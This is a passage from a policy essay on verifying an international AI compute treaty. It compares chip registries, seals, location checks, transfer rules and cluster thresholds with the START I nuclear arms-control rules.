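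The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The claim of infeasibility now looks weak. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, although they never put this in writing and Nvidia did not respond when journalists asked. Nvidia then announced that it would require its own version. Cost is not a good objection either. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and a network of landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over 7 million chips, even the higher figure is less than $2 per chip each year.

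The objection about security is stronger. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that its chips should have no kill switches or backdoors, because hackers could find and use them, as Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported. Chinese officials have warned the company against tracking features for similar reasons. A location check only requires a chip to sign a number, which is far from being able to turn it off. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, claims the bill forbids kill switches. But the passage it quotes only rules out reading the bill as requiring them, which is weaker than a ban.

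Chinese buyers also have reason to worry that tracking could lead to further controls. Brass and Aarne have already suggested that regulators might one day remotely lock chips in restricted places. Next year, Foster plans to propose requiring each advanced chip to verify a licence before it goes online. A buyer cannot easily confirm that a tracking program does only what the seller says, especially when the seller's government has openly discussed doing more. American lawmakers can ignore this worry when they write export rules, but it would be hard to ignore in an agreement that China had to sign.

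### Serial numbers, seals and returned chips

Delay-based checks cannot see a chip before somebody plugs it in, which is when many seem to disappear. Physical checks can cover that period.

| Check | Works on boxed chips | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reading serial numbers on site | Yes, if the inspector can open the boxes | Stickers can be moved to dummies; visits are costly |
| Live video tour | Yes, if staff open the boxes on camera | Staged rooms or AI-generated video |
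| Return of a randomly chosen chip | Yes | Needs a list of chips and somewhere to receive them |
| Tamper-evident seal | Yes | Somebody has to come back and examine it |
| Delay-based check | No | Needs power, a network and a protected key |

The dummy servers in the Super Micro indictment show that a serial number is reliable only if it stays attached to its chip. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors examine labels for tampering and confirm that the machines work. The best check is to switch on a few machines and have their chips sign a challenge. Inspectors can use the printed serial numbers to choose which machines to test, and the signatures to check whether those machines are real. If the machines are still in boxes, inspectors would have to unpack a sample and power it up.

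An owner could also send chips to the inspectors. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a place such as an American embassy. If a fraction *f* of a large fleet is missing, the chance that *n* requests include at least one missing chip is

$$P = 1 - (1-f)^n$$

If 5 percent of the chips are missing, 45 requests give a 90 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip, whether the fleet has 10,000 chips or a million. If only 1 percent are missing, the same chance requires about 230 requests, which for a fleet of 100,000 is only about half the number of chips that technicians would replace in a normal year. A flight from southern China to Singapore takes a few hours, so a determined owner might bring a missing chip back in time, but a smuggler who has sold the chips can't easily get one back. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring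 an established courier to make it harder to return a missing chip in time.

A tamper-evident seal is a numbered closure that nobody can open without leaving a visible mark. Nuclear inspectors protect their cameras in a similar way, with housings that show any attempt to open them. If a server builder sealed each crate at the factory, an inspector who found the seal intact months later could be fairly sure, without opening the crate, that the contents had not changed. Seals cost very little and cover what delay-based checks miss. They become less practical once the machines are running. At a replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year, the owner would have to open a rack of 72 accelerators about once every three years to replace a failed chip, and more often for other parts. Each time, an inspector would have to attend or the owner would have to explain the broken seal.

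## START-style rules applied to accelerators

A location check can show where a chip is, but it helps a treaty monitor only if governments have agreed where the chip may be. START I set such rules for launchers through areas, notices and quotas. An agreement on accelerators would need rules that serve the same purposes, though often by other means.

### Proposals for tracking chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early scheme for governments to verify limits on AI training. The scheme starts with a directory of who owns each data-centre AI chip. From the factory onwards, every batch would have a known holder, responsible for any chips that went missing. Inspectors would pick chips at random from the directory and read their serial numbers, partly to confirm that the owner had not secretly resold them. Owners who did not want inspectors inside could ship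 the chosen chips to a neutral site. Shavit would exempt the small share of chips that individuals buy.

Later proposals kept the directory of chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggested that chip makers, sellers and resellers report each transfer to a ledger, which auditors could use to establish who was liable for a diversion. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues proposed that inspectors compare chip identifiers with declared inventories. This check is part of one of their ten methods, which they would combine because each has gaps that another can cover. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of checks. Some work on the chip, some use equipment outside it, such as network taps, and some depend on people, including whistleblowers.

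*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that believes advanced AI could cause human extinction. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run of more than $10^{24}$ operations. Accelerators in one place or linked for joint work would have to be in a declared facility if their combined capacity exceeded that of 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than nearly any hobbyist would spend, and would take about two years to reach the training limit.

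Other proposals set higher thresholds. Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* would require licenses for clusters above $10^{17}$ operations a second, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* for those above $10^{18}$. An H100 performs about $10^{15}$, so the thresholds are roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Seven call for a registry of chip locations, but only the MIRI draft would gather chips into monitored facilities.

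Several of these works cite START. Shavit mentions that Russia allowed American inspections of its missiles in return for the same assurance about American ones. Wasil and colleagues cite START I's permanent monitors and New START's 18 inspections a year as precedents for inspecting data centres, and Scher and colleagues cite START I's exchange of site coordinates as a precedent for declaring them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) uses nuclear agreements as a case study, including the INF Treaty and both START treaties. It reports no known major failure in verifying these three, and concludes that with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI chips would be ones that nuclear arms control had managed.

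These precedents mostly concern declarations, inspections and factory monitoring. The other parallels in the table, marked as inferred, follow from the START rules, not from a published proposal.

| START I rule | Job it did | Equivalent for accelerators | Source of the parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted area | Fixed where launchers belonged, and how many | Declared site with a power limit | Scher and colleagues for declared sites; the power limit is inferred |
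| Deployment area | Allowed movement without notice | Free movement within one campus | Inferred |
| Relocation | Explained launchers on the road between bases | Advance notice, serial numbers, sealed crates, a deadline and a quota | Inferred; Scher and colleagues propose the notice |
| Limits on spares | Slowed breakout | Declared warehouses with a cap on stock | Inferred |
| Portal monitoring | Counted new missiles | Counts at chip packaging and server assembly | Scher and colleagues, from the INF Treaty |
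| Open display | Exposed a surplus at short notice | Signed replies from a whole site, with a power reading | Inferred |
| Operational dispersal | Let forces scatter in a crisis | Emergency moves with a full count afterwards | Inferred |

### Declared sites and free movement

START I limited the shelter space in a restricted area, so a surplus launcher had to stand outside. A data centre's power supply is a better guide to what is inside than the size of the building. A site with 100,000 H100s needs about 130 megawatts for the servers alone. If its grid connection and generators can deliver only 160 megawatts, the owner cannot run another 50,000 there at full speed, but could still store them there switched off. The parties would also have to recalculate the limit whenever newer chips did more work per watt.

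START I kept its sites small so that a satellite could count the launchers in each. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues sets no maximum size. It favours a few large sites because inspectors have to be able to monitor them all, and it suggests placing them within 12 hours of an international airport. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each country would submit a register of its clusters, listing the chips' location, type, number and serial numbers and the links between them. It would then update the register at least every 90 days.

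Launchers had large deployment areas because roaming protected them from attack. Accelerators gain little from roaming, so their zone of free movement could be a single fenced campus. Technicians could move servers between halls and replace failed parts without notifying anyone, but the operator would have to explain any server found outside the fence.

A delay-based check can confirm from a distance that a chip is inside a larger zone. A reply within 1.3 milliseconds places a chip within 200 kilometres of a server, about the radius of the largest deployment area under START I. But a secret cluster in a warehouse 50 kilometres from the declared site would pass the same test. The zone would share the weakness of START I's deployment areas, where an undeclared launcher on the road looked just like a lawful one.

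The MIRI draft instead bases free movement on quantity. Sets of chips below the 16-H100 limit could be kept anywhere, provided that nobody linked them into a larger cluster or rotated them between sites to defeat monitoring. Five hundred flats with 16 H100s each would hold 8,000, and no single flat would look unlawful. The draft would require governments to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales to catch this, which is a weak safeguard if the government itself is running the scheme.

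### Warehouses and factory gates

A spare missile was only useful for breakout if there was also a spare launcher. Similarly, a boxed accelerator needs a rack with power and cooling. The number *B* that an owner could bring into use quickly is

$$B = \min(\text{chips in storage},\ \text{empty powered places})$$

An owner with 20,000 chips in warehouses and powered space for 6,000 more could install 6,000 within days or weeks. Installing the rest would require building work that satellites might detect. Inspectors should therefore record empty racks as well as stored chips.

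Owners do not need many spares for repairs. A site with 100,000 accelerators loses only about 450 a year to faults, so a stock of 1,000 would last two years. New machines awaiting installation are a larger group, and they could have a separate allowance if they stay in sealed crates in a declared warehouse and the owner installs them by a fixed date.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts broken and surplus chips as working ones until the treaty's technical body certifies their destruction, so an owner cannot write off good chips as scrap and keep them. The United States and China could also cap annual production to prevent stockpiling.

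Their small size makes new chips harder to count at the factory than missiles. American monitors at Votkinsk could ignore anything too small to hold an SS-25, but a finished accelerator fits in a coat pocket. Monitors would therefore have to count inside the plant, for example with the continuous video of key machines that Shavit mentions. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would monitor production from memory and processor manufacture through packaging and testing to server assembly. Any plant they could not monitor would have to stop production.

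Packaging and server assembly are natural places to count accelerators. At packaging, workers join the processor to its memory, and the result can carry one serial number. Suppose a packaging plant ships 100,000 accelerators in a quarter, and server builders report 99,000 installed and 500 in stock. The missing 500 must have disappeared between packaging and assembly, so inspectors would need to search only that part of the supply chain.

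The packaging count would be the stronger of the two, because there are many server builders but few packaging plants. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Taiwan's TSMC dominates advanced packaging and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. But START's monitors worked in the territory of a treaty party, and Taiwan might not be able to join an accelerator treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement like the one that lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect Taiwan's nuclear facilities. China has its own chipmakers, so it would also have to let monitors into their plants.

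A count at the factory gate cannot cover chips that left before it began. Epoch AI, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to China as a whole and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to leave about a million unaccounted for. START I had the same problem, on a far smaller scale, with missiles built before the monitors arrived.

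### A display without satellites

An open display let one side check a base by satellite at short notice, without sending anyone. For accelerators, a monitor could choose a declared site and require every chip there to sign a random number within an hour. This would improve on a satellite photograph by identifying each chip and by leaving the owner too little time to bring missing ones back from another city.

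But an open display was meant to reveal launchers that should not have been there, while signed replies reveal only which declared chips are absent. If a site declares 100,000 accelerators but has 110,000, all the declared ones can reply correctly while the extra 10,000 send nothing.

A power meter would help, because the extra chips would draw about 13 megawatts at full load. The owner could switch them off for an hour, so the meter would have to run all the time. Even then, a data centre's power use varies with its work, so a surplus of 10 percent might not stand out. Inspectors would still have to walk the halls and compare serial numbers with the register.

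The MIRI draft allows challenge inspections of suspected secret sites, with access within 24 hours. These require consensus in an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. START I was no stronger, since a party could refuse a visit to an unlisted site. But each side could inspect listed sites, within its quotas, without the other's approval, and an AI treaty should keep at least that right.

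### Moving 8,000 accelerators

Suppose a company wants to move 8,000 H100s, in 1,000 servers of eight, from a declared site that has 100,000 to another declared site in the same country. The second site has 40,000 and enough power for 50,000. The country has a million accelerators.

START I allowed 15 percent of a country's deployed mobile launchers to be relocating at once. The same share here would be 150,000 accelerators, so all 100,000 at the first site could be moved at the same time. A limit of 10 percent of the accelerators at the site they are leaving would be more useful. It would allow 10,000 to be in transit at once, so this shipment could go ahead, but a second one of the same size would have to wait until the first had arrived.

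START I allowed 25 days for a relocation, which would be far too long for accelerators. If 16 H100s take two years to reach the amount of training compute that the MIRI draft bans, a shipment of 8,000 would take about a day and a half. A government with a secret building and 10 megawatts of power ready could divert the shipment, complete a banned training run and still deliver the servers on time. A five-day deadline would make this harder, but sealing the crates would do more to prevent it.

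The move could then go as follows:

| Day | What happens | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days before | The company reports both sites, the route, the dates and all 8,000 serial numbers, and waits for approval | Scher and colleagues require 14 days and approval; START I required 24 hours, with identifiers only afterwards |
| 1 day before | Inspectors test a sample of servers, watch the packing and seal the crates | Scher and colleagues let inspectors observe transfers |
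| 0 | The crates leave, and the register shows 92,000 at the first site and 8,000 in transit | START I also limited the number away at once |
| 5 | The last crate has to arrive, and inspectors check the seals | START I allowed 25 days |
| 7 | The company has to confirm the arrival | START I also allowed 48 hours |
| 19 | Every accelerator has to be installed and must have signed a challenge | No equivalent in START I |

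On arrival, inspectors would open a sample of crates even if the seals looked intact. If 25 of the 1,000 servers were missing or were dummies, testing about 90 at random would give a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the 25. The sample would give early warning of a problem before the signed replies provide the full count by day 19.

Now suppose that only 7,800 of the 8,000 accelerators respond. At the normal replacement rate, about two would fail in 19 days, but rough handling might break more, and a faulty network switch could disconnect 25 servers at once. Because the cause could be innocent, the company would at first only have to show inspectors the 200 unresponsive accelerators within 24 hours. If they were all there, the company could repair or replace them, and any broken ones would stay on the register until their destruction was certified.

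If the accelerators were not at the second site, inspectors would examine the seals and search the first site for servers that never left. The company could not move any more accelerators from either site in the meantime. Whoever last signed for the missing crates would have to account for them, following Shavit's rule on custody. Shavit also expects an investigation when an owner reports losing a large number of chips. If evidence suggested that the accelerators were in a particular building, another government could ask for a challenge inspection there.

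The parties would have to agree in advance on how large a shortfall matters. Two hundred missing accelerators are 0.2 percent of the first site's stock, fewer than the site would replace in half a year, so the loss could fall within a tolerance set for the whole site. But they are 2.5 percent of the shipment, which is hard to explain by ordinary faults. The tolerance should therefore apply to each shipment, with a running total of losses for each owner, because ten such losses would add up to 2,000.

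The treaty's threshold also affects how serious the loss is. Under the MIRI draft, 200 H100s are more than 12 times the largest cluster allowed outside a declared site, and could complete a banned training run in about two months. Under Aguirre's proposal, they would be too few to need a licence. Wasil and colleagues argue that small-scale chip smuggling deserves a weaker response than an illegal training run. By that standard, a first loss of 200 would justify an investigation and a freeze on transfers, but not an accusation that the government had broken the treaty.

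### Emergency moves

Operational dispersals let a country scatter its launchers when it feared an attack. Accelerator owners have less need of such a right, because a server can't compute on a lorry and needs power and cooling before it can run again. But a flood, a fire or the threat of an air strike could still leave an owner unable to wait 14 days for approval to move accelerators.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows emergency transfers, but the country must report them as soon as practicable. The treaty's technical body then verifies that the transfer took place as reported, but the draft sets no deadline for this check. START I likewise required no special count after a dispersal.

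A better exemption would suspend only the waiting period. The owner would send the serial numbers and destination within 48 hours of the move. Within 30 days of the end of the emergency, every accelerator would have to reply from a declared site or be available for inspection. Inspectors would recount the chips at both the original site and the destination, since an owner could otherwise falsely report an emergency and claim that chips had burned. The recount would not endanger anyone because it would happen after the threat had passed.

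### Private owners and feared targets

START governed weapons that belonged to two states, whose armed forces could order a launcher to stay where it was. Most accelerators belong to companies, which buy, sell and rent them, so each government would need domestic laws to make its companies comply. There are more than 20 million leading AI chips in the world, compared with a few hundred launchers, so the register would have to be largely automatic.

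Delays would also cost companies money. At the 2025 price, 8,000 H100s cost about $250 million. If they remain useful for four years, each idle day costs roughly $170,000, so a 25-day journey would cost more than $4 million. The owner and the monitor both want short trips, but they disagree about approval, because a company that has to wait two weeks for permission may lose a customer. Routine transfers between declared sites could go ahead automatically after a shorter notice period unless inspectors asked to see the chips.

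START I had some deliberate gaps to help launchers survive an attack, such as letting crews hide them under trees. Accelerators do not need to be hidden, so an AI treaty could close these gaps. It would still have to protect business secrets, since a register of every transfer would reveal when a company was expanding. Governments could keep the register confidential, as they did with START I's coordinates.

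The greater difficulty is that a list of data centres could become a list of targets. Scher and colleagues write that consolidated sites are easier to watch, and easier to disable if a country persists in violating the treaty. They count this as an advantage because it would deter breakout, but a government that expected its own sites to be targeted would not see it as one.

Baker replies that states have accepted similar risks before. Nearly all disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. The comparison works well for nuclear power plants and missile silos, which, like data centres, cannot move. It is weaker for mobile missiles, because a launcher could leave its declared base in a crisis.

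Disclosure would change little for the largest sites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has used public sources to identify facilities that house 15 percent of leading AI chips, and intelligence agencies presumably know of many more. Fear of disclosure is more reasonable for small or military sites that an adversary has not found. The MIRI draft would give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive facilities and rely more on technical checks there, but governments would still have to declare them. Some would probably refuse to sign on those terms.

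### Every chip or only large clusters?

The simplest treaty would cover large clusters rather than individual chips. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of accelerators, and a building that holds that many is hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres only above about 10,000 H100s, which draw about 10 megawatts. In the one study they rely on, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones.

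Monitoring only large clusters would also keep the workload small. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough power for about 100 H100s. Universities and small companies would mostly be exempt, which would address much of the privacy concern raised in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

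An owner can escape monitoring aimed at large clusters by splitting them up. One site of 100,000 accelerators could become 20 sites of 5,000, each too small to monitor, with their work coordinated over the internet. Supporters of the cluster approach can reply that this is inefficient. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) agrees, but argues that the inefficiency is a reason to track chips. Because scattered sites need more hardware for the same work, a register that covers most chips is hard to evade, and a large number of chips that stopped reporting would raise an alarm.

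Small clusters may also be enough for some dangerous work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a ban on certain AI research. Existing models could help carry out the banned research, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Inspectors could therefore be highly confident of compliance only if they monitored virtually all relevant clusters. This objection does not apply to a treaty that limits only large training runs.

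Time also works against a fixed threshold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If a dangerous model needs a cluster of $C_0$ accelerators today, then after *t* years it needs

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{3^t}$$

A requirement of 100,000 accelerators would fall to about 11,000 after two years and 3,700 after three, well below what satellites can reliably find. The draft would restrict research to slow this decline, but compliance with those restrictions would be much harder to verify than the location of a building.

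Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as thresholds fall. Tracking new chips would hold up better, because each has a serial number from the start, whatever the size of the cluster it joins. They do not address how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is the problem START was built to solve. Unless foreign monitors are at the factories and can inspect the sites, the accuracy of a national register depends on the honesty of the government that runs it.

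Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of chips, which weakens the objection that tracking every chip would cost too much. Shavit estimated that 232,000 chip inspections a year would give a 90 percent chance of detecting a banned training run of about $10^{25}$ operations among 10 million chips, if each chip kept a log of its work. At 1,000 inspections per person, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. With 20.2 million chips and the same assumptions, it would take about 470. Detecting smaller runs would take many more inspections, though. For an owner with 100,000 chips, Shavit's estimate rises from 60 inspections a year for a run of $10^{26}$ operations to more than 24,000 for a run the size of the one that trained GPT-3, a model from 2020.

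A better argument for concentrating on clusters is that many old chips lack the security features that a reliable log or location check requires, and hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner. Scher and colleagues answer that the danger comes from the absolute number of untracked chips, so it will remain even though new chips will soon outnumber old ones. They are right about the danger, but inspectors cannot use a register to find chips that owners have not declared. Finding those chips will depend on sales records, whistleblowers and searches for the buildings that house them.

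*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that chips spread among many small owners will be much harder to bring together later. It suggests limits on direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power instead. This would make both approaches easier but would also give the large cloud companies more control over who can use AI.

START I counted launchers by site and tracked each mobile missile by its identification number. An AI treaty could use both methods, depending on an accelerator's age. New accelerators would be registered at packaging and stay on the register until they were destroyed. For existing ones, governments would declare the largest clusters first. Scher and colleagues describe a staged option in which sites with more than 100,000 H100s have ten days to declare, and those with more than 10,000 have another 30 days. Inspectors would then work down to smaller sites as far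 as their evidence allowed, though at present they probably couldn't get close to sites as small as 16 H100s.
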